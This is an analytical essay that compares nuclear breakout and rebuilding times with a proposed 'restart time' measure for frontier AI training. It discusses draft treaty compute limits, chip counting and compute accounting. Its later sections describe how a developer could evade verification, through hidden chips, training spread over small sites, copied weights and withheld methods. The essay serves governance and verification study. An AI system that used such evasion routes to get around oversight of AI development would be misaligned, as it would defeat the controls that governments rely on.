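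Governments would also argue about the evidence. Inspectors may have to visit a secret plant to prove that it exists, but the Security Council might refuse to support a visit without stronger evidence. Perkovich and Acton think the world would have to accept a lower standard of proof, such as a balance of probabilities. That would save time but lead to more false accusations, and the 2002 American estimate of Iraq's weapons programme shows how serious a false accusation can be. Governments also protect their allies. When South Korea was found to have carried out undeclared enrichment and reprocessing experiments, the United States lobbied the IAEA's Board not to find it in breach.

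Automatic penalties would remove some of the delay. If inspectors reported a serious violation, every state would have to stop investing in the violator and trading arms with it, without waiting for a vote. Perkovich and Acton doubt that states would agree to this. Governments would fear being falsely accused and would hesitate to commit to punishing a country powerful enough to retaliate. The five permanent members of the Security Council can veto action against themselves or their friends, and at least one would probably insist on keeping that right.

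Perkovich and Acton are more optimistic about national intelligence agencies. They say that, with the possible exception of the Manhattan Project, no state appears to have run a significant secret plant for producing fissile material without at least arousing strong suspicion. Their claim is probably too generous, given Iraq's enrichment effort before 1991 and Argentina's secret plant at Pilcaniyeu. They also note that suspicion has often failed to lead to action.

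This does not lead them to reject virtual arsenals. They expect the nuclear-armed states would insist on some ability to rebuild, at least for a while. They also expect that allies who now rely on American protection would be less likely to seek their own weapons if the United States could rebuild in weeks, but they are not sure this would still be true if rebuilding took several months. They propose that governments ask their weapons laboratories to study which rebuilding abilities other states could tolerate and which would make their own country safest.

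### Objections that don't depend on speed

Müller, one of the experts Perkovich and Acton invited to respond to their paper, could accept virtual arsenals only as a stage on the way to a more complete zero. He thought permanent readiness would keep alive the belief that nuclear war could come at any time, and would require permanent organisations of "arsenal-keepers" with an interest in preventing that last step. Perkovich and Acton add that many states without nuclear weapons would see virtual arsenals as another way for the old nuclear powers to keep their privileges.

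If states took Müller's last step, rebuilding times would slowly rise as the old teams retired. States that wanted to stay ready would have to hold regular drills. Ford warns that inspectors would have to distinguish a drill from the start of real rearmament, and that a drill during a crisis could set off the race to rearm that it was meant to prepare for.

Ford also questions the assumption that states want nuclear weapons only to deter other nuclear weapons. A small state that fears invasion by a stronger neighbour might break out even if it knew the neighbour would soon rearm, because it would rather both sides had nuclear weapons than face a superior conventional army without them. A state that wanted prestige might make the same choice. Weaponless deterrence would hardly affect either state, however quickly its rivals could rebuild.

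Other participants in the debate thought its basic terms were still unclear. Doyle, in *Eyes on the Prize*, supported eliminating nuclear weapons as instruments of national security but called their "abolition" an idea that nobody had yet defined. Brad Roberts, another of the experts who responded to Perkovich and Acton, wrote that people understood the restraint abolition would require far better than the deterrence it would need. A state that had scrapped its weapons but kept the cores could claim to be at zero, and so could one that had closed its laboratories and lost its experts, though the second would take years longer to rebuild.

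If every state's rebuilding time rose from 3 months to 3 years, while the differences between states and the speed of detection stayed the same, the main arguments would not all change in the same direction.

| Argument | What it depends on | If everyone needed 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals would soon rearm too (Acheson-Lilienthal Report, Schell) | The difference between A and B, and the detection delay | No change |
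| A hidden weapon would give its owner a monopoly (Kahn) | B's rebuilding time | Much worse |
| A short war could end before the victim rearmed (Waltz) | B's rebuilding time | Worse |
| Other governments would act too late to stop A (Perkovich and Acton) | A's rebuilding time | Better |
| A crisis would start a race (Schelling) | Both times, and whether the plants would survive an attack | More time for diplomacy, but still a reason to be first |
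| Some states would break out whatever their rivals did (Ford) | Neither time | No change |
| Permanent readiness would keep nuclear institutions alive (Müller) | Neither time | Little change if teams still stood ready |

The same estimate of rebuilding time can therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on whether it describes the violator or the state that has to respond. Governments that rely on sanctions or inspections want the violator to be slow, while those that rely on their own ability to rearm want to be fast themselves, which makes it hard to ask their rivals to be slow. Schell's argument is the least sensitive to how long rebuilding takes, but it depends on quick detection and on small differences in rebuilding time between states. Current estimates are too rough to show that those differences are small.

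Perkovich has since put more weight on politics. In 2025 he published *Rethinking a Political Approach to Nuclear Abolition* with Fumihiko Yoshida and Michiru Nishida, who also wrote about the costs of a Japanese bomb. According to Arms Control Today's *September 2025 Books of Note* (2025), the book argues that strategies for dealing with nuclear danger should start from political and security conditions more than from the number or quality of weapons, while acknowledging that this may frustrate supporters of both disarmament and deterrence. The Iranian case supports that emphasis, since the Security Council's members had years of warning and still disagreed about what to do.

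## Measures meant to make rearmament slower

Some disarmament specialists have asked how an agreement could lengthen the time a state would need to rebuild nuclear weapons, which most of the debate over eliminating them took as given. They call this making disarmament more "irreversible", by which they mean that rebuilding should take longer, cost more and be easier to detect. Most of them accept that no state can completely lose the ability to rebuild. The idea goes back to the 1990s, when the United States and Russia wanted to keep material from dismantled warheads out of new ones.

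### Nine steps and their delays

*The Balance of Confidence and Feasibility in Irreversible Nuclear Disarmament* (Mayhew, Sokov and Bernstein, 2025), a report for the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, gives the most detailed estimates. It divides disarmament into nine steps and estimates how much most of them would delay a state's return to ten or more weapons. It discusses the harm to civilian nuclear power for only some steps, so several entries in the last column are inferences.

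| Step | What the state would have to redo | Estimated delay | Cost to civilian nuclear power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take warheads off missiles and aircraft | Put them back | No figure | None |
| Monitor stored warheads and cores | Take them out of storage | No figure | None |
| Destroy the cores | Make new ones | Months to a year with a working factory, otherwise years | None |
| Stop making cores | Restart the factory | Months or years | None |
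| Destroy or disable the core factories | Build new ones | Several years | None |
| Dispose of HEU and plutonium | Produce new material | At least 2–5 years | HEU becomes saleable fuel, but plutonium is expensive to get rid of |
| Destroy military enrichment and reprocessing plants and plutonium-production reactors | Build new plants or convert civilian ones | About 5 years, less with a large civilian industry | None if the plants are purely military |
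| Stop funding weapons laboratories | Reassemble and train design teams | No figure | Some monitoring of civilian research |
| Destroy all enrichment and reprocessing plants | Build new ones | 5–10 years, perhaps more | The end of most nuclear power |

These figures are the judgement of Mayhew and colleagues, who do not show how they reached them. The endpoint is ten or more weapons for most steps, but a single weapon for the military plants and a few dozen for the last step. The figures in the column also cannot be added up, because a state could rebuild a core factory and an enrichment plant at the same time.

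Mayhew and colleagues point out that the steps could achieve much more together than separately. As an invented example, suppose a disarmed state needs 8 months for weaponisation work that doesn't require fissile material, and 1 month for final assembly. It could get the material immediately from an old military stock, in 2 months from a commercial enrichment plant, or in 60 months by building a new plant and producing it there.

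| What the agreement removes | Months to material | Months to a device |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 9 |
| The military stock | 2 | 9 |
| The commercial plant | 0 | 9 |
| Both | 60 | 61 |

Removing only the stock of material or only the plant that produces it does not delay the device, but removing both delays it by more than four years. Elbahtimy and Peel (2023), in *Nuclear Weapons Production Complexes in a Disarmed World*, likewise warn that closing the production plants achieves little if the state keeps a stock of material.

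The estimate of two to five years for disposing of HEU and plutonium looks too long for a state with a large commercial enrichment plant. The plant in the earlier example could produce ten significant quantities from natural uranium in about a week once its operators had reconfigured it.

### Getting rid of the stocks

HEU is easier to dispose of than plutonium. Operators blend it with natural uranium or LEU until it is suitable for power reactors, and selling the fuel helps pay for the work. Under a 1993 agreement, Russia blended down 500 tonnes of weapons-grade HEU, equal to 18,000 significant quantities at 90 per cent enrichment, and sold the product to the United States. American monitors could not watch Russia dismantle the weapons, but they could take measurements between the later stages.

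Blending weapons-grade uranium down to 5 per cent fuel delays rearmament less than one might expect from the drop in enrichment. A state that stored the fuel at home could return it to weapons grade with less than a third of the original enrichment work. Most of the delay comes from sending the fuel abroad or burning it in a reactor, so an agreement would have to require one or the other.

Plutonium is harder to dispose of, because a reprocessing plant can separate it again from whatever the state mixes it with. In 1994 the US National Academy of Sciences proposed making surplus plutonium about as hard to recover as the plutonium in spent fuel. The United States and Russia agreed in 2000 that each would dispose of 34 tonnes, or 4,250 significant quantities. They planned to burn it as MOX fuel or mix it with highly radioactive waste. The Academy had estimated that even the fastest method would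 take at least ten years, and both methods proved more complicated than it had expected. The two governments never settled on a method, and Russia formally left the agreement in 2025.

The United States finished destroying its declared chemical weapons in 2023. *Disposal Destruction and Disarmament* compares that effort with the stalled effort to reduce the plutonium stockpile. The two efforts faced similar challenges, so technical difficulty alone does not explain why the plutonium remains.

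Even disposal to the Academy's standard would have a limited effect in a state with a reprocessing plant. The IAEA estimates that such a state could turn the plutonium in spent fuel into weapon components within one to three months.

### Limits on enrichment and reprocessing

Mayhew and colleagues also interviewed and surveyed officials from three of the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear-armed, and from 14 others. Two of the three nuclear-armed states favoured restrictions on the fuel cycle, while the states without weapons were evenly divided. Most supporters wanted a limit on uranium enrichment levels and a ban on reprocessing, with the same rules for all states. The sample is small, but the responses suggest which limits governments might consider.

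A 5 per cent limit on enrichment would affect nuclear power very little, because most power reactors use fuel below that level. It would also add little time to rearmament, because a large commercial plant could finish enriching the uranium for a first weapon within hours once its operators had reconfigured it.

Limiting the plant's capacity would be far more effective, but it would also be a much greater burden. A plant small enough to take a year to produce one significant quantity could do only about a twentieth of the enrichment that one large power reactor needs. The 2015 deal could aim for a year partly because Russia supplied the fuel for Iran's only power reactor. A country with dozens of reactors could accept the same limit only if it relied on foreign suppliers for nearly all its enriched fuel.

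A ban on reprocessing would be a small burden for most countries, since their reactors run on fresh low-enriched uranium. It would be a larger burden for France and Japan, which recycle plutonium as fuel. The ban would delay rearmament by the time needed to build a new reprocessing plant. Estimates of that time range from a few months for a crude plant to ten years or more. The ban would not delay a state that already held separated plutonium at home, as Japan does.

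Destroying every enrichment and reprocessing plant would add the most time. Inspectors would also find it easier to check that a known site had no plant than to check how a state was using one, though searching a whole country for hidden plants would still be very hard. Reactors that run on natural uranium do not need enrichment, but Mayhew and colleagues think these would be unacceptable too, because they produce plutonium. They do not expect governments to agree to such a ban unless another energy source replaces nuclear power first.

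### Plants with several owners

Multinational ownership is a possible compromise, in which several countries would own an enrichment plant together and sell its fuel to all of them, so that none needed its own plant. Urenco, an enrichment company owned by Britain, the Netherlands and German energy firms, already works in roughly this way. This would disrupt nuclear power much less than closing the plants.

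Shared ownership would not slow enrichment if the host government seized the plant, because the centrifuges would work as fast for the government as they did for the company. The other owners have no troops in the host country to prevent a seizure.

It can improve detection, because foreign managers would know about a seizure on the first day and governments could hardly dispute the evidence. In the earlier example of a twelve-month breakout, immediate detection would cut the time other governments need from 9 months to 7, which helps them as much as adding 2 months to the breakout time would.

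Shared ownership is a reasonable protection against the gradual diversion of material, but a poor one against seizure by a state that has secretly finished the rest of its weaponisation work beforehand. Such a state might need only a few weeks to reconfigure the plant, enrich the uranium and turn it into weapon components, while other governments would still need 7 months.

The owners could make a seizure less useful by keeping the centrifuge designs, the spare parts and the most skilled work in foreign hands. The host might then struggle to reconfigure the plant, repair it or copy it at a secret site. Putting the plant in a country that had never worked on nuclear weapons would help even more, because that country would need years for the other steps in making a weapon. But sharing a plant can also spread knowledge. A. Q. Khan learned about the centrifuges he later built in Pakistan while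 working for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco.

### Closing the weapons plants

Elbahtimy and Peel list six things an agreement could do to a weapons plant, roughly from easiest to hardest to reverse: cap its output, freeze its work, modify it for inspection, disable it, convert it to another use, or dismantle it. They give almost no estimates of how long reversal would take. The main exception is North Korea, which agreed in 2007 to disable some of its plants, partly by removing equipment and storing it. It could have restarted them within 6 to 18 months.

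The order is only approximate, because the effect depends on how thoroughly a state carries out each measure. Under the 2015 deal, workers filled the core vessel of Iran's Arak reactor with concrete, disabling it almost as effectively as dismantling it would have. Converting a workshop that made plutonium cores to make plutonium reactor fuel keeps most of the staff and equipment useful for weapons, while turning it into a medical centre does not.

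Some of the measures help without making a restart slower. Modifying a plant for inspection mainly improves detection. A freeze stops a state from building up material, and North Korea's programme had apparently still not made up for the plutonium it did not produce between 1994 and 2002. But North Korea was able to restart the frozen plants when the freeze agreement collapsed.

States would also have to keep the plants that dismantle warheads open until the last warhead was gone, and these plants can usually assemble warheads too. The United States does both at one plant, Pantex in Texas. Breakout times would therefore be particularly short while disarmament was still under way.

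Even destroying a factory may not guarantee a long delay. In past US-Russian treaties, "eliminating" a site usually meant removing only the parts essential to its old role. Mayhew and colleagues add that 3D printing could make it easier to produce cores in a small, hidden workshop.

France is the best example of a nuclear-armed state closing its production plants. In 1996 it announced that it would close and dismantle the plants at Marcoule and Pierrelatte that had made plutonium and HEU for its weapons. In 2010 it declared the dismantling irreversible, after showing the sites to foreign diplomats, independent experts and journalists. Mayhew and colleagues regard the declaration as a political commitment not to rebuild, and say other states broadly accepted it without intrusive inspections. Yet most officials they surveyed did not think a disarming state's declaration would be enough to show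 that it was not rebuilding its military plants. In 2018 North Korea also invited journalists when it said it had destroyed its nuclear test site, and other governments now suspect it of rebuilding there.

The French closures did not harm civilian nuclear power, because France kept a commercial enrichment industry next to Pierrelatte and a large reprocessing plant at La Hague. For the same reason, the closures would probably add little to France's breakout time if it disarmed. France also kept the fissile material from its old warheads, so it would not need to produce any to build its first new weapons.

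### Letting the weapons complex decay

An agreement could also lengthen the breakout time by letting the whole organisation behind the weapons fall apart. American critics in the early 1990s called this "structural disarmament" and meant it as a warning because they thought the government was deliberately shrinking its weapons complex. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats the same process as a way to make disarmament last.

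He describes a weapons complex as a network of materials, skills, institutions and shared beliefs about what the weapons are for. Governments have to keep putting money and effort into holding it together. In "weak decline", a state stops using the network but keeps its parts, so it can restart fairly easily. In "strong decline", people have left, equipment is gone and the institutions no longer work together. A determined state could still rebuild, but the time and money required might deter it.

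A decline like this began in the United States after the Cold War. Senior officials lost interest in nuclear weapons, ambitious officers looked for other careers, and safety violations stopped uranium work at the Oak Ridge weapons plant in 1994. The government then spent heavily to halt the decline, so the American case cannot show how long a weapons complex takes to pass from weak to strong decline, and Ritchie gives no estimate.

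His best evidence is the end of nuclear testing. To win over doubters in the Senate, President Clinton promised to keep the ability to resume tests, and to consider leaving the test ban treaty if a serious problem arose with an important weapon. This is conditional reversibility, in which a government accepts a lasting restriction only because it keeps a credible way to reverse it. The Senate rejected the treaty anyway in 1999, but the United States has kept its moratorium on explosive tests since 1992.

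The US ability to resume nuclear testing then became less credible. From 1993 the government was supposed to be able to carry out a test within 24 to 36 months. In 2017 it allowed 6 to 10 months for a simple test with waivers, and 60 months for one to develop a new capability. The laboratories ran exercises and kept a list of retired experts. Even so, a 2021 study from Johns Hopkins University concluded that the country would struggle to meet these deadlines, because the teams had dispersed and much of the equipment was out of use. John Hopkins, a former senior official at Los Alamos, thought that testing "would in essence have to be reinvented, not simply resumed".

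Ritchie is sceptical that a disarmed state could keep a weapons complex ready for use. That seems fair, but the United States had thousands of working weapons and little urgent need to test them. A disarmed government that relied on rebuilding for its defence would have a stronger reason to pay for readiness, and it might not need a test.

Letting weapons skills decay does not directly harm nuclear power, but a civilian nuclear industry slows the decay by keeping some of those skills in use. After South Africa disarmed, sixteen of its former weapons experts threatened to sell what they knew, though they later said they had been bluffing to get better pensions. Jobs in the civilian nuclear industry would make such threats less likely but would keep the experts in practice, whereas work in an unrelated field would let their skills fade.

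### Long times or matched times

Supporters of irreversible disarmament want rebuilding to take years, so that other governments have time to stop it. Supporters of weaponless deterrence want rebuilding to be quick, and equally quick for every rival, so that a state that cheats soon faces other armed states. Demolishing a factory that makes warhead cores slows rebuilding, which the first group wants and the second does not, so no agreement can fully satisfy both.

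Mayhew and colleagues only partly avoid this problem. They argue that the strongest sanction against a violator is the prospect that other states will rearm too. But if every state had taken all nine steps, rearming would take years, and in the meantime a violator that had secretly kept a few weapons would have nothing to fear from that threat.

The measures would also affect states unequally. Suppose A and B in the invented example both give up their military stocks and plants, but only A has a commercial enrichment plant. A still needs 9 months to build a device, while B now needs 61. If B starts rebuilding one month after A, A is the only armed state for 53 months. Before the agreement, when both needed 9 months, A would have been the only armed state for one month.

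Closing only military plants could make weaponless deterrence much less stable, because state A would still have a commercial enrichment plant and state B would have none. B's government would then have a good reason to build one before it signed the agreement. To remove this difference, the agreement would have to close A's commercial plant too, which is the kind of measure that harms nuclear power most.

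## A restart-time measure for frontier AI training

Analysts have no established equivalent of breakout time for AI. They could adapt the nuclear methods to construct one by listing what a developer still has, choosing an endpoint and scheduling the work in between. The result could be called restart time, meaning how long a state or company that had stopped training frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) would need to train such models again. The measure is constructed from published figures.

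A developer trains a model by using specialised chips in data centres to run a very large number of calculations over a large body of data. The calculations gradually adjust billions of numbers called weights. The finished weights are a computer file, and anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes FLOP, the total number of operations in a training run, from FLOP per second, the speed of the hardware. FLOP corresponds roughly to the separative work in a uranium enrichment job, and FLOP per second to the capacity of the enrichment plant.

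### What a developer still has

The starting point has several parts, and an agreement could leave some in place while removing others.

| Input | What to record | What the developer must do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Number, speed and connections between them | Buy or make new ones |
| Sites | Buildings with cooling and fast networks | Build or convert them |
| Power | Supply available at each site | Get a grid connection or install generators |
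| Weights | Finished and partly trained models | Train again from the beginning |
| Staff, code and data | People who have managed large runs, with their software and training data | Hire, relearn and experiment |

Staff matter partly because they have tacit knowledge, as weapon designers do. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier AI research. Their report, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, contains a full draft treaty.

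Model weights have no close nuclear counterpart, because a developer can hand them over and keep a copy, which a state cannot do with plutonium.

### Three finish lines

Restoring a stored model is the easiest finish line to reach. It probably takes hours or days if the developer has the weights, the software and a working data centre. The developer gains nothing new, but the restoration would matter if the agreement had required it to withdraw that model.

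Completing a training run with a stated number of operations takes much longer, and how long it takes is the easiest to calculate. However, the run can still produce a poor model.

Governments would care most about a stated capability, such as a certain score on a set of difficult tests. The amount of computation needed to reach it depends on the developer's methods, and nobody can be sure a model has reached it until someone tests the model.

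### How long the run takes

The time for a run of a known size is simple arithmetic:

run time = total FLOP / (chips × FLOP per second per chip × share of peak speed achieved)

The last term allows for the time chips spend waiting for data from memory or from each other.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing used for AI, lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. xAI released the model in July 2025, and RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) cites the same estimate as the record that September. Developers have since released much stronger models, usually without disclosing the computation used, so the true record is probably higher now.

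Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, and achieves 40 per cent of that peak. Nvidia's H100, a chip that analysts use as a common unit, has roughly this peak speed.

5 × 10^26 / (100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 1.25 × 10^7 seconds

That is about 145 days. On the same chips, a run the size of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, would take about six days.

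As a check, Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours, which 100,000 chips could supply in about 102 days. For both of Epoch AI's estimates to be right, the chips must have achieved about 57 per cent of their peak speed, not 40. Epoch AI warns that both figures rely on xAI's often vague public statements. Outsiders can rarely observe what share of peak speed the chips achieve, and here it changes the estimated training time by six weeks.

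The size of past runs is often uncertain too. When a developer publishes too little, Epoch AI infers the computation from the model's test scores, and it found in its own checks that these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of that size could change the 145 days to as few as 66 or as many as 318.

The number of chips varies even more. *Colossus 2*, Epoch AI's page on the data centre xAI built in Memphis, puts the site's computing power at about 1.1 million H100s in August 2026. At the same 40 per cent, Colossus 2 could complete the 145-day run in 13 days. That share might fall with so many chips, because the connections between them can become a bottleneck. Still, large sites can complete runs of older sizes quickly. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that the largest site at the end of 2025 could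 complete that many in a month.

The formula leaves out the experiments a developer runs before the final training run. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), most of the computing that OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into research and experiments, not final training runs. If the experiments need as much computation as the final run, the same 100,000 chips need 290 days in all. A developer that had kept its code and records could skip many of the experiments, much as a former weapon state could skip tests of a design it already trusts.

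### Better methods

Epoch AI estimates that better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of performance by a factor of about three each year, with a range from two to six. These improvements would greatly shorten the time needed to match the capability of today's 145-day run, but they would not change how long a run of 5 × 10^26 operations takes.

| Yearly improvement in methods | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years |
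|---|---|---|---|
| None | 145 days | 145 days | 145 days |
| Twofold | 72 days | 36 days | 4.5 days |
| Threefold | 48 days | 16 days | 14 hours |
| Sixfold | 24 days | 4 days | 27 minutes |

The 27-minute figure is hard to believe and mainly shows that these rates become unreliable when extended very far. Even after two years, the published range gives estimates from 4 to 36 days.

Progress is also uneven. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2. Another such discovery would immediately reduce 145 days to 20, and outsiders might not know about it.

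The rate would probably be lower under an agreement, because researchers need chips for experiments and the agreement might restrict the research itself. An analyst could reasonably use no improvement as the slow case, threefold improvement as the fast case, and sixfold for governments that want to be very cautious.

Restricting research has a less obvious effect on how long a run can sensibly last. Epoch AI argues that runs of more than about nine months are not worthwhile on current trends, because a developer could get a better result by waiting for better methods and chips. Its figures imply a simple formula, where ln is the natural logarithm and 1.35 is the yearly improvement in what a given sum spent on chips will buy:

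longest sensible run = 12 months / ln(3 × 1.35) = 8.6 months

If an agreement stopped methods from improving but chips kept getting better, the limit would rise to 12 / ln(1.35), or about 40 months. A developer with 12,000 chips could complete the 5 × 10^26 FLOP run in that time. A small hidden cluster that is not worth running in today's race could therefore become worth running under an agreement, if its owner were willing to wait.

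### Sites and chips

A developer that has lost its data centres must build or convert one. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts the time at about 4 months for the fastest frontier data centre completed so far and 12 months for the fastest planned at gigawatt scale.

Most builders are slower than xAI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives a range of 1 to 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to a gigawatt of capacity, and the one-year figure was xAI's own projection for Colossus 2. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* reports estimates from the consultancy SemiAnalysis that xAI reached its first 200 MW there in six months, while other companies took around 15 months to build comparable clusters. By August 2026, Colossus 2 had about 946 MW for its computing equipment alone, so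 it did reach gigawatt scale, but this does not show whether it did so within a year of starting construction.

The example cluster of 100,000 chips would need about 170 MW, well under a gigawatt. This figure uses Epoch AI's assumptions for Grok 4, which come to about 1.7 kW per chip, including networks and cooling. If a developer could build such a site in 4 months, it would finish the 5 × 10^26 FLOP run in under 9 months, including construction. A developer that spent 12 months building a site like Colossus 2 would finish later, even though its run would take only 13 days. For a run ten times as large, the large site would finish first, taking about 16 months in total, while the small site would take more than four years.

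The time needed to obtain chips depends mostly on whether the factories are still working. An advanced chip usually takes several months to fabricate and package, and a new customer may also have to wait its turn. Supply can be fast after that. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power available to OpenAI grew from 386,000 to about 1.74 million H100-equivalents during 2025, an average of about 113,000 a month. At that rate, one large customer could fill the example cluster in under a month, not counting the wait between placing an order and getting the first chip.

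If an agreement scrapped the existing chips and dismantled the supply chain, Scher and colleagues think a country might need a decade or more to build the necessary infrastructure. They do not show a calculation, but the supply chain is narrow. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* says one company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips.

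A developer can do many of these jobs at the same time, such as ordering chips, putting up the building, arranging power and preparing data. Epoch AI normally allows 150 days between a finished roof and first operation, for fitting out the interior, installing racks and connecting the network. That is longer than Finke's 4 months for a whole site, so the fastest builder must have shortened this work or overlapped it with construction. Training can't start until some of the chips are running, though Epoch AI thinks developers could add more partway through a run with enough engineering effort.

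Leaving out that last refinement, the schedule is:

restart time = longest of (chips, site, staff and data) + run time

The table assumes that staff and data are ready and that new chips take 6 months, which is an invented figure. The last two columns give the total in months.

| What the developer has kept | Months for chips | Months for site | Run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP | Same capability after two years of threefold progress |
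|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips in a working data centre | 0 | 0 | 4.8 | 0.5 |
| Chips in storage, but no site | 0 | 4 | 8.8 | 4.5 |
| No chips, but factories that can supply them | 6 | 4 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| No chips and no supply chain | 120 or more | 4 | More than 120 | More than 120 |

Two years of improvements in methods cut the restart time to about a ninth for a developer with a working data centre, but only to 60 per cent for one that has to order chips. As methods improve, a larger share of the restart time is spent buying and building physical things.

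### The start line in the 2025 draft

Under the draft from Scher and colleagues, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, one five-hundredth of the compute used to train Grok 4. The coalition would have to approve and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and developers could use only approved methods in those runs. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, a quantity that cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Scher and colleagues describe the draft's numbers as best guesses.

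The limit on chips helps enforce the limit on training. At 40 per cent of peak speed, an unmonitored cluster of the permitted size, 16 H100s, would take five years to reach the training limit of 10^24 FLOP. The 100,000-chip cluster would reach it in about seven hours.

The draft doesn't require anyone to destroy chips. Monitored data centres could keep running existing models, so a developer wouldn't need to restore them. For new training, the developer would be in the situation described in the first row of the table, with chips, building and power all in place. It could complete a run the size of Grok 4's in about five months, or in two weeks at a site like Colossus 2.

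Scher and colleagues acknowledge this objection and say that scrapping the chips would give other countries much more time to intervene. They chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using today's AI, and they expect strong verification and a willingness to enforce the rules to make up for the short restart time. A nuclear agreement that leaves commercial enrichment plants open involves much the same tradeoff. The permitted runs would also keep some engineers in practice, as a civilian nuclear industry does.

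A developer might save time by continuing to train an old model instead of starting again. The draft counts any such training as a training run, so the rules would cover it, but a developer who had decided to break them could still do it.

The 10^24 FLOP limit would lose its effect as methods improved. If they improved threefold a year, a run just under the limit would match today's 5 × 10^26 FLOP run after about 5.7 years. At twofold a year this would take 9 years, and at sixfold about 3.5. These figures assume that the improvements work equally well for small runs, which may not be true. At the threefold rate, the limit on unmonitored chips would also have to fall, from 16 H100s to about 5 after one year and fewer than 2 after two. This is why Scher and colleagues want to restrict research as well as chips. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose instead that experts keep revising the threshold,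 lowering it when a model reaches a given level on a broad set of tests with less computation than before.

### What inspectors could count

Large data centres are hard to hide. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the site Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle as the largest in November 2026, at about 1,037 MW. That is more power than the city of San Diego uses on average. Epoch AI estimates the power of such sites from satellite pictures of their cooling equipment, though it says the true cooling capacity can be twice or half its model's estimate.

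Inspectors with access could do much better. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) says that inspectors could use existing technology to visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. Their task is easier because ownership is concentrated. Epoch AI found that five American companies held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Inspectors could also track new chips from the few factories that make them.

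They would first have to agree on a unit. The draft defines an H100-equivalent mainly by a chip's speed at 16-bit arithmetic, but ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses 8-bit speed and says Epoch AI does too. A chip that is relatively better at one than the other would count differently under the two definitions.

Inspectors can know where the chips are without knowing what they are being used for. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which a data centre records its work and inspectors check the records, for example by rerunning part of the work. The data centre must then show that its unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run.

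The accounts would have to be very exact. A site with 100,000 chips has 876 million chip-hours a year. At 40 per cent of peak speed, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 700,000 chip-hours, or 0.08 per cent of that total. If inspectors could explain 95 per cent of the site's work, the unexplained 5 per cent would be enough for more than 60 such runs. The same gap looks less serious for a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which would take about 40 per cent of the year's chip-hours. Inspectors could therefore rule out a very large run far more confidently than they could enforce the draft's exact limit.

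### Hidden chips, copied weights and unpublished methods

Chips that inspectors never find are the closest equivalent to an undeclared stock of plutonium. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimates that all the AI chips sold have the combined computing power of more than 15 million H100s. A 1 per cent error in that total would equal 150,000 H100s, more than the example cluster contains. According to *AI data centers*, Epoch AI's researchers had located sites with about 44 per cent of the world's AI computing power by September 2026. The rest gives a rough idea of how much inspectors would still have to search for, though it is not necessarily hidden, and governments could demand sales records that Epoch AI cannot.

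Small sites would be harder to find than large ones. Scher and Thiergart warn that a state could spread one training run over many of them, each with perhaps 5,000 chips. Twenty such sites would match the example cluster, and each would draw only 8 or 9 MW, though the connections between them might slow the run. Partly because small sites would be hard to find, Scher and Thiergart would concentrate on tracking chips and the factories that make them rather than looking for secret buildings. Hidden chips would lose value as they failed or fell behind newer ones, whereas hidden plutonium lasts for decades.

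Inspectors could not count copies of weights, because copying a file leaves the original in place and nothing goes missing. Scher and Thiergart suggest strong security to stop weights from leaving a monitored data centre. This could work for new models, but it would not rule out copies made before the agreement began. An analyst should therefore assume that a developer can restore any model it has trained, unless there is good evidence that it can't.

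Unpublished methods may be the hardest to assess. Inspectors could interview researchers, and governments could encourage whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues also point out that finding an unfamiliar technique in a permitted medium-sized run would be evidence of forbidden research. But a developer could keep its best idea out of those runs and save it for a restart.

Hidden chips and unpublished methods also multiply each other's effect. With 5,000 hidden chips and today's methods, a run equivalent to Grok 4's would take almost eight years. If the developer also had methods nine times as efficient, the run would take less than eleven months. Inspectors who had correctly counted every other chip would still misjudge the restart time by seven years.

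## Comparing AI restart time with the time to detect and respond

In 2026 several writers compared the time a developer would need to build more dangerous AI in violation of an agreement to the time governments would need to detect the violation and respond. They mostly assumed the developer still had strong models and chips but had agreed not to develop more advanced AI, so their estimates are closer to breakout times for Iran than to rebuilding times for a disarmed state.

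### A pause defined by breakout time

One proposal, published online in September 2026 ahead of a summit between the American and Chinese presidents, is based on the 2015 Iran deal. It would permit an AI model only if a skilled, well-funded team starting from that model would still need at least a set time to develop a dangerous one. An AI would count as dangerous if it could improve itself without human help or help someone carry out an attack with biological weapons.

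The target restart time is at least two to three years. The author thinks slow institutions need a year to react, and would rather aim for three years and get one than aim for one year and get four months. Both examples allow for an estimate three times too long. That margin may be too small, because a two-year forecast of run time varies by a factor of nine across the published range for improvements in training methods alone.

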